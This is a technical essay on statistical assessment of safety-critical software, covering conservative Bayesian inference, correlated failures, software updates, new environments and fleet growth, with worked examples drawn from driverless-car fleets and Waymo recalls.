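After a clean record, the worst case puts the whole of φ₂ on a system with a pfd just above b and a λ of 1. Such a system does not meet the claim but almost always passes. The rest of the prior is the same as in ordinary CBI, with θ on a pfd of exactly ε and the remainder just above b. As long as φ₂ is no more than 1 − θ, this gives

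confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ₂)(1 − b)^n + φ₂(1 − b)]

The formula leaves out φ₁ because it hardly matters. The longer a record goes without a failure, the less likely it is that the system alternates between failing and succeeding.

The table uses the earlier example of an assessor who starts with 75% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim 10⁻⁴. In the last column, the assessor instead starts with 75% confidence that the program has no faults, so ε is 0.

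| Demands without a failure | No doubt about independence | 1% chance of positive correlation | 1% chance, and the program may be fault-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 79% | 98.7% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

With a 1% doubt, confidence peaks at 97.5% after about 54,000 demands and then falls, so the assessor can never claim 99%. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and independent demands has only a 5% chance of 300,000 successes in a row, while the perfectly correlated system still has a 99.99% chance, so a longer run of successes is stronger evidence for the worse, correlated system. Salako and Zhao show that any φ₂ above zero eventually makes confidence fall unless the system may be fault-free.

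A fault-free program always produces a clean record, so it remains as good an explanation as the correlated system. Every other possibility fades, and confidence rises towards a ceiling:

ceiling = θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ₂)

With θ at 0.7, φ₂ at 0.1 and b at 10⁻⁴, the ceiling is 0.875. More testing cannot raise it, because both remaining explanations predict further successes. The assessor needs a different kind of evidence that reduces φ₂. Salako and Zhao suggest several ways a bad system could pass a long test, and testers can look for each of them. The demands may all have been easy, the program that generates them may never produce the ones that cause failures, or the checks on the output may miss failures.

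Because of this ceiling, an assessor can reach confidence C only if φ₂ is below about θ(1 − C)/C. If the assessor is 70% confident that a program has no faults (θ = 0.7), the limit is 3.7% for a claim at 95% confidence and 0.7% for one at 99%. If φ₂ is as large as 1 − θ, so that all the assessor's doubt about the system could involve correlation, confidence stays at about 70% however many tests the program passes.

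Near the limit, a small increase in φ₂ can make a claim useless for a safety system. Suppose that θ is 0.7, ε is 10⁻⁵ and the system has passed 100,000 demands. If independence is certain, the assessor can claim a pfd below 0.000047 at 99% confidence. A 0.2% chance of positive correlation raises this bound only to 0.000062, but a chance of about 0.3% raises it to roughly 0.1, because the possibility of correlation then accounts for more than the 1% of doubt that the claim allows.

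For cars, the eventual fall in confidence is much less important than the ceiling. In the earlier example, which treated miles as independent, 90% starting confidence and 271 million miles without a death gave 99.4% confidence that the cars were as safe as human drivers. A 1% chance of positive correlation reduces that to 98.3%, and a 5% chance reduces it to 94.3%, below the usual 95% threshold. With the 1% chance, confidence would not fall to 75% until about 31 billion miles without a death.

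### Why a failure can raise confidence

If λ is 1, a system either always succeeds or always fails. This possibility limits confidence after a record without failures, but one failure among many successes rules it out. The worst case must then have a smaller λ, and a system with a smaller λ and a pfd above b would probably have failed more often in a long record.

The table compares a failure-free record with one that has a single failure somewhere in the middle. The assessor with a 1% doubt about independence now also believes that the pfd cannot be below 10⁻⁶. This lower bound is needed because, after a failure, the worst case depends on the lowest pfd that the assessor thinks possible. The last column applies Salako and Zhao's model to this example.

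| Demands | Confidence with no failures | Confidence with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 97.5% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| 300,000 | 79% | 99.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 86% |
| 2,000,000 | below 0.1% | 0.1% |

After 50,000 demands the failure lowers confidence, as common sense suggests, but after 300,000 it raises confidence by about 21 percentage points. The failure shows that the test was able to produce and detect a failure, which a clean record can never show, but not that the software is better. Testers can get the same assurance about the tests by planting a known fault in a copy of the program and checking that the tests find it.

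Salako and Zhao's main example with observed failures is a driverless car, where each mile is a demand and a fatality is a failure. The claim is that the probability of failure per mile (pfm) is below 10⁻⁸, about the rate for human drivers, with a goal of 10⁻¹⁰ and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵. If there are no fatalities, confidence in the claim rises and then falls as the miles accumulate, as it does for the protection system. With a few fatalities, confidence starts much lower but later climbs close to certainty. Each further fatality greatly increases the number of miles needed to support the claim. Fatalities in consecutive miles increase it more than the same number of isolated ones, because consecutive fatalities are more likely in a car whose failures cluster.

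They conclude that confidence can grow towards 100% after some failures. The last row of the table shows that this growth does not always last. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ should fail about 20 times in two million demands, so strong correlation again becomes the easier explanation for a single failure.

With some starting beliefs, failures leave the assessor with no confidence that the system meets the goal. If φ₂ is at least as large as θ and the failures are isolated, then in the worst case every system that meets the goal has a λ of 1. Such systems cannot produce a mixture of successes and failures, so the confidence falls to zero and stays there. The same happens if φ₁ is at least as large as θ and two failures occur in a row, because every system that meets the goal could have a λ of 0, which makes consecutive failures impossible.

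### Where the one-step model breaks down

In the Klotz model, the chance of failure depends only on the previous outcome, which is not true of the city-wide event. A trip that follows a failed trip fails with probability 0.495, slightly below 0.5 because the failed trip may have been the last of the day. With x at 0.0005 and λ at 0.495, the Klotz model gives an 8% chance of 10,000 clean trips. The i.i.d. formula gives 0.7%, and the true figure is 90%.

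The Klotz model's error comes from returning the risk to its normal low level after every success. On an event day, half the trips succeed, but the next trip is still at high risk. The model therefore predicts many bursts of about two failures instead of a few batches of about 50. A λ of 0.98 would reproduce the 90%, but the model would then predict unbroken strings of failures instead of the event day's mixture of failures and successes.

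An assessor who estimates λ from a record of failures can therefore badly underestimate the correlation. This does not affect Salako and Zhao's worst case for a clean record. In any system with a pfd of x, however long its memory, the chance that every demand succeeds cannot exceed the chance that the first one does, which is 1 − x. A λ of 1 reaches that limit, so dropping the one-step assumption could not make a bad system more likely to pass.

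Salako and Zhao also note that the model uses a single λ throughout, so it cannot represent correlation that occurs only some of the time, such as that caused by seasonal bad weather on a flight path. The model treats all failures alike. They recommend checking any model against a slightly more general one that includes it as a special case, and repeating the step if doubts remain.

Salako and Muhammad model dependence between successive decisions by a driverless car's safety monitor, with separate states for a correct decision, a false alarm and a missed hazard. The claim is that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong, and the engineering goal is one in 10,000. In their example, the i.i.d. model gives the highest confidence in the claim, and every curve that allows for dependence eventually falls to zero as the error-free record grows. The curves stay close to the i.i.d. one for longer when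 the assessor starts with more confidence in both independence and the goal. In their model, each decision still depends directly only on the one before it, although an AV monitor may make several decisions about the same hazard.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

Few engineers would accept having 0.3% confidence in a system after a million successes in a row. Most would conclude that its pfd was well below 10⁻⁵. The worst case rules out that conclusion because it places all of the assessor's 75% probability at exactly 10⁻⁵.

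If the assessor can also justify 50% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁷ or better, the same million successes give at least 97.8% confidence, even with the 1% chance of positive correlation. Confidence still falls eventually, but it does not drop below 75% until about 28 million demands.

Salako and Zhao's 2022 paper, which uses complete priors for the pfd, shows the same sensitivity. Its three assessors all expect a pfd of 10⁻⁴ on average, but they begin with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the true value is no higher. Each gives a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative. After a million demands without a failure, confidence is about 0.8% for the least confident assessor, 17% for the next and 91% for the most confident, whose prior puts much more weight on pfds near zero. All three would be almost certain of the claim if they assumed independence.

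Salako and Muhammad (2025) defend CBI in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They say that the constraints are the assessor's real beliefs, and that the worst-case prior only shows how critically someone could interpret the evidence while respecting them. They call it misguided to complain that a result is too conservative. In their view, a result of zero means that the stated beliefs are too weak to exclude an unfavourable explanation, and the remedy is to find evidence for stronger beliefs.

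They also say the method is conservative only relative to the chosen model, the evidence and the exact claim. In the city-wide example, the robotaxi service would pass a CBI assessment based on an i.i.d. model without any warning, because that model leaves out the possibility that outcomes are correlated.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but the assessor still has to choose φ₂, and a λ of 1 is an extreme form of correlation. If the assessor can show from the design that failures come in bursts of two at most on average, so that λ is no higher than 0.5, then 100,000 failure-free demands give 99.97% in the example with a 1% doubt, compared with 96.5%.

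Resetting a reactor protection system between randomly drawn demands provides that kind of evidence. The remaining φ₂ mostly reflects possible mistakes in the test, which engineers can investigate. The same argument doesn't work for a robotaxi fleet's failures during power cuts or road closures, because the cause is in the city and lasts longer than any one trip. An assessor of those failures should put φ₂ close to 1, in which case a long run of failure-free trips provides almost no evidence about them.

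## How updates, new environments and growing fleets affect the estimate

A Bernoulli process has one fixed pfd. In the formula pfd = Σ P(x) · F(x), P(x) is how often demand x occurs and F(x) is whether the system fails on it. A software update changes F(x), and a new city or season changes P(x). Either change can alter the pfd, and if it does, the successes before and after it belong to different processes.

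Suppose a version that never fails completes 9,000 demands. Its replacement has a pfd of 0.001, so it has a 37% chance of completing its first 1,000 demands without a failure. If it does, an assessor who pools the two records will count 10,000 successes and claim with 95% confidence that the pfd is below 0.0003, which is less than a third of the replacement's true pfd.

### Frozen software and frequent releases

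Owners of protection systems avoid the problem by changing the software as little as possible. Bishop and colleagues describe this as a traditional rule for the critical functions of safety-critical systems and explain that changes undermine the confidence gained from expensive verification. The rule suits a reactor protection system, whose task is well understood and hardly varies. Makers of driverless cars are still developing their product, and they have a reason to change it whenever they enter a new city or find a fault.

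Waymo's safety recalls are a partial record of its changes. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall usually means it updates their software or restricts where they drive. The table draws on four reports to the American regulator, NHTSA, the earliest being *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). It also draws on two November recalls described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

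| Problem | Response | Dates | Cars recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions with chains and gates | New software | 7 November to 26 December 2024 | 1,212 |
| Passing stopped school buses | New software | 5 to 17 November 2025 | 3,067 |
| Flooded roads with higher speed limits | Limits on where and when cars drive | From 20 April 2026 | 3,791 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | New software and changes to operations | 16 to 29 June 2026 | 3,871 |
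| Police directing traffic at junctions | New software | Completed 6 November 2026 | 4,488 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; software fix still to come | November 2026 | 4,488 |

Ordinary releases are in addition to these. Waymo's school-bus report to NHTSA describes the correction as outside the normal release schedule. The correction came 11 weeks after the release that brought out the fault.

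A release also takes time to reach every car. The release for chains and gates took seven weeks, and the last barrier collision Waymo reported happened during that rollout, on 11 December 2024. To assign that collision to the right version, an assessor would need to know which software the car was running.

Some of the fixes were incomplete. The recall documents for closed lanes list 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November 2026, including three on the last day, all after the June update for construction zones. Thirteen incidents in 38 days had led to the June recall. The fleet had grown since then, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen.

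The school-bus correction is also in doubt. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 cars to find out whether the correction was adequate. Most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had installed it. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). It had 12 in seven weeks in autumn 2025, so a later change probably worked, if police and school districts were still watching as closely.

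### Starting the count again

The strict approach is to discard the old record at every update. When failures are frequent, the lost evidence is quickly replaced. At its pace in spring 2026, Waymo's fleet drives about 42 million miles in 11 weeks. Human drivers would have about 160 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars would have about 29 at their average rate so far. The miles driven on one release are therefore enough to support a claim about injuries.

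The same 42 million miles are far too few to judge the risk of death. Even if no one dies, they support only 37% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than the national rate for human drivers. At 95% confidence, they show only that it is below about 6.5 times the human rate. If every update restarts the count and updates keep coming every 11 weeks, a fleet of this size never reaches the 275 million miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers.

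### Arguing that the new version is no worse

The alternative is to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Regulators in other fields accept arguments like this, using standards such as "substantially equivalent" for medical devices and "globally at least equivalent" for European railways. If the argument is certainly right, the old record counts in full, and any error is on the side of caution because the new version may be safer.

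An assessor is rarely certain, and the 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues extends conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to cover the doubt. The assessor states a probability θ that the old version meets the engineering goal ε, and a probability w that the new version is no worse than the old. The old version then drives m miles without a death and the new one n miles. The claim is that the new version's death rate per mile is at most p. The worst case consistent with these beliefs has only three possibilities:

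- Both versions exactly meet the goal, with probability θ + w − 1.
- Both versions are just short of the claim, with probability 1 − θ.
- The old version is almost perfect and the new one is just short of the claim, with probability 1 − w.

Multiplying each probability by the chance of a record without deaths gives

confidence = A / (A + B + C)

A = (θ + w − 1)(1 − ε)^(m + n), B = (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(m + n), C = (1 − w)(1 − p)^n

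Miles driven by the old version reduce B but not C, because an almost perfect old version would have produced a failure-free record anyway. Only miles driven by the new version can reduce C.

The table uses the earlier example. The assessor is 90% confident that the old cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers. The last column assumes no deaths over a record as long as Waymo's.

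| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed after 69 million old miles | New miles needed after 271 million old miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 0 |
| 95% | 73 million | 22 million |
| 90% | 117 million | 88 million |
| 80% | 177 million | 162 million |

Zhao and colleagues report the 99% and 80% cases after 69 million miles, and give a figure of around 170 million miles for the 80% case. The other figures come from their formula. In this example, no number of miles is enough if w is 10% or less.

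With 80% confidence in the new version, the assessor requires more miles than for the old one, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the goal. A manufacturer that repeats its full verification for each release could justify 90% confidence again, and would then need 69 million miles without relying on any argument about the old version.

A longer record for the old version can increase the number of miles the new version needs. In the 80% case, the requirement falls to about 161 million new miles after 358 million old ones, then rises to 258 million after ten billion. A record that good makes it likely that the old version was almost perfect, and the model allows for the new one to be far worse.

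That possibility accounts for most of the loss of confidence, and an assessor who can put a limit on the harm from an update can be much more confident. Suppose the assessor can show that an update could at most double the death rate. After 271 million clean miles with the old version, confidence in the new version is at least 97% before it has driven at all, even if the assessor thinks every update makes the cars somewhat worse. If the limit is a tenfold increase, confidence is at least 92%.

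### What "no worse" can rest on

Zhao and colleagues suggest three sources of evidence: intensive simulator testing before each release, libraries of regression tests, and checks that machine learning has stayed within safety constraints. Regression tests find only the kinds of failure that their writers anticipated, and changes to one part of the software can expose faults in another.

Waymo's school-bus failures involved a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses. The feature was already in the software and had caused no known trouble before the August 2025 release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that release, the software began to classify cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way. A test with a stopped car partly in a bus's path might have caught this, but an engineer reviewing changes to the prediction software had little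 reason to run one.

A cleaner history of updates would raise confidence in the next one, but slowly. With a uniform prior, 20 releases in a row that were no worse than their predecessors give 21/22, or 95%, confidence that the next will be no worse either. Reaching 99% takes 98 such releases, or about 20 years at one every 11 weeks. The history would also have to track the kind of failure being estimated. Waymo noticed its school-bus problem within weeks because the events were fairly common, but a release that doubled the death rate could be replaced before anyone noticed.

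The argument is stronger when a separate safety monitor prevents most accidents and the update doesn't change that monitor. Even then, the monitor's probability of failure per demand depends on which hazards the new driving software creates.

### New cities and seasons

Zhao and colleagues apply the same formula to a move between cities. After 69 million miles without a failure in one city, an assessor who is 99% confident that the next city is no more dangerous needs another 19 million failure-free miles there. Austin was the exception in the insurance institute's comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, which is a reason to doubt such confidence.

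When software moves to a new environment, assessors can observe how often different conditions occur, even though nobody can list the demands on which the software fails. Bishop and colleagues describe two lines of research that use this. One monitors changes in use and updates the prediction, and the other makes the prediction more pessimistic so that it still holds after a change. Bishop and Povyakalo's 2017 method for adjusting a confidence bound to a different profile belongs to the second.

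The simplest adjustment multiplies the old bound by a ratio. If no class of demand is more than r times as common in the new profile as in the old, and the chance of failure within each class stays the same, the new pfd is at most r times the old one. In the earlier example, adverse scenarios rise from 9% in summer to 14% in winter, so r is 14/9, or 1.56. A car whose summer pfs is at most 1.8 in a million therefore has a winter pfs of at most 2.8 in a million. Its actual winter pfs in that example is 2.3 in a million. Making the same claim for winter as for summer takes 56% more testing.

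The ratio doesn't limit the pfs in conditions that the old profile lacked. Suppose 2% of scenarios in a new city involve snow and the cars have never driven in it. The assessor then has to test their pfs in snow separately. Keeping snow's contribution to the total pfs below one in 100,000 requires a pfs in snow below 0.0005, which takes about 6,000 failure-free snow scenarios to show at 95% confidence.

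Restricting a service also changes the profile. The flood restrictions that Waymo reported to NHTSA removed demands that are riskier than average, which lowers the pfd, so an estimate from the old record is conservative. Giving up freeways may instead raise the risk per mile. If a fifth of the miles were on freeways, with 0.2 crashes per million miles, and the rest on streets, with 0.8, the average would rise from 0.68 to 0.8 when freeway driving stopped, even though street driving would be as safe as before.

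### Extrapolating a falling failure rate

Reliability growth models estimate how the failure rate changes as a system is updated. They assume that developers try to fix the fault behind each failure, so the gaps between failures tend to lengthen, and extrapolate that trend. In the Duane model, one of the oldest, the expected number of failures after t miles is a·t^b, where b below 1 means improvement. Suppose a car has had 100 failures in 100,000 miles and b is 0.5. The average so far is one failure per 1,000 miles, but the current rate is b times the average, or one per 2,000 miles. By 400,000 miles, the model predicts 200 failures in total and a current rate of one per 4,000 miles.

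In a 2019 study, Zhao and colleagues fitted eight such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports to California, which contained 528 disengagements. The reports gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random points within that month's mileage, and repeated this to check that the placement didn't affect the results. After each disengagement, every model predicted the median distance to the next one using only the data up to that point.

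The models disagreed, so the researchers compared their predictions with what happened. If a model is well calibrated, about half of the actual distances between disengagements should be shorter than its predicted medians, and the same should hold for other percentiles. Most models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers used each model's past errors to correct its later predictions, which removed most of the bias and brought the models closer together. At the end of the data, their best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

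Growth models are useful for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe enough. A downward trend in failures over many updates doesn't mean that every update is an improvement, and the decision is about the latest version. If that version is much worse, a growth model will keep predicting improvement until failures occur. With a disengagement every few thousand miles, a large fleet would reveal the change within a day. But at the human death rate, a fleet driving 550,000 miles a day would have about one death every 170 days, and a release used for 11 weeks would be replaced well before then.

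Zhao and colleagues write in their 2025 survey that growth models "cannot be trusted a priori" and are especially problematic for highly reliable software. The 2020 paper gives the models a smaller role, as a source of prior beliefs for CBI. This would require a record of hazardous events that excludes needless takeovers by nervous drivers. It would also require evidence that predictions the models make with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely checked.

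### Predicting a period instead of bounding the pfd

Bishop and colleagues' 2021 method replaces the limit on the pfd with a minimum confidence that the fleet will get through a coming period, such as the next year, without a mishap.

The assessor starts with a probability, say 90%, that the system has no faults that could cause a mishap, and so has a pfd of zero. The assessor assumes nothing about the pfd in the other 10% of cases. After T demands without a mishap, the method finds the pfd that gives the lowest probability of completing the next period without one. This worst value lies between the extremes, because a high pfd would probably have caused a mishap already and a very low one will probably cause none in the next period. For a future period of 5T demands, it is about 0.37/T.

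A system with that pfd has a 69% chance of surviving the first T demands. Surviving them therefore reduces the 10% prior doubt to 0.069 / (0.9 + 0.069), or 7.1%. Such a system has an 84% chance of a mishap in the next 5T demands, so the overall risk is 0.071 × 0.84, or 6%. The assessor can be at least 94% confident of no mishap in those demands.

Confidence that the system will keep running without failure depends only on the ratio of future to past demands. After T demands without failure, it is 97% for the next T demands and 93% for the next 10T. It never drops below 90%, the prior probability that the system is fault-free, because a fault-free system survives any period. A uniform prior gives only a one in six chance of surviving the next 5T demands. The higher confidence comes entirely from that 90% prior probability.

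The method still needs a fixed pfd. Suppose a fleet has run for a year and its operator wants to cover the next five, with a release every 11 weeks, or about 24 releases. If each release has a 1% chance of introducing a relevant fault, the chance that at least one does is 21%, much larger than the 6% risk in the calculation. So on public roads the method works only between upgrades, unless someone can show that the changes do no harm.

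Bishop and colleagues also doubt that anyone could justify a high probability of a zero pfd for a car's main driving software, which is complex and relies on machine learning. A simple safety monitor on a truck in a mine is a better candidate. For more complex systems, a pfd very close to zero is enough. If the probability of a mishap is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, the risk of a mishap over the next 50 million miles is at most 0.5%.

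### How fleet growth shortens the margin

If the number of cars and the way they are used stay the same, 5T demands take five times as long as the first T did. Two months without a failure can therefore support a prediction for the remaining ten months of a one-year pilot.

A growing fleet uses up its margin sooner. If a factory delivers cars at a constant rate, the number on the road rises in proportion to time, and the total number of demands rises with the square of time. Reaching 6T demands therefore takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long as reaching T, so the margin lasts about 1.45 times the time already elapsed, whatever the constant delivery rate.

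The table shows how long 95% confidence lasts after one clean year, for different prior probabilities of a fault-free system.

| Prior probability of no relevant faults | Fixed fleet | Fleet growing from zero at a constant rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 92% | 5 years | 17 months |
| 82% | 1 year | 5 months |
| 72% | 6 months | 2.7 months |
| 50% | 2.4 months | 1.1 months |
| 10% | 2 weeks | 1 week |

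If a fleet is already large when the count begins, its result falls between the two columns. Waymo's recalled fleet, for example, grew from 3,067 cars in its school-bus recall to 4,488 in its November 2026 recalls. A fleet that grew between those sizes during a failure-free year, and kept adding cars at that pace, would take about 2.9 more years to drive five times as much as it had in that year.

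Sudden expansion shortens the margin. After five years of constant production without a failure, the margin is 7.2 years. If the manufacturer then opens an identical second factory, it drops to 5.8 years, and if production instead quadruples, it drops to about 4.5. The margin recovers as the larger fleet accumulates its own record, so a manufacturer that plans to expand can build up a larger margin first.

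### After the first mishap

A single mishap invalidates the argument, because it shows that the pfd isn't zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early in operation. If the target is fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres is a strong warning.

Even a good car will eventually have mishaps. If its pfd is the required 10⁻⁸, it has a 10% chance of at least one mishap in the first 10 million demands and a 50% chance in the first 70 million. After such a mishap, an assessor cannot easily tell a good car that was unlucky from a car ten times worse that had been lucky, and the 2021 method does not help. After many hundreds of millions of demands, there are enough mishaps to estimate the rate with ordinary statistics, if the rate is stable.

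The manufacturer will usually respond to a mishap with an update. Bishop and colleagues cite an upper limit on the total number of accidents, which applies if each accident gives developers some chance of removing the fault that caused it. If half of all repairs succeed, a fault causes at most two accidents on average, so a car design with 20 faults would have at most 40 accidents on average over its lifetime, however many cars the manufacturer builds. The limit holds only if repairs add no new faults. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may move the pfd up and down without a definite decrease.
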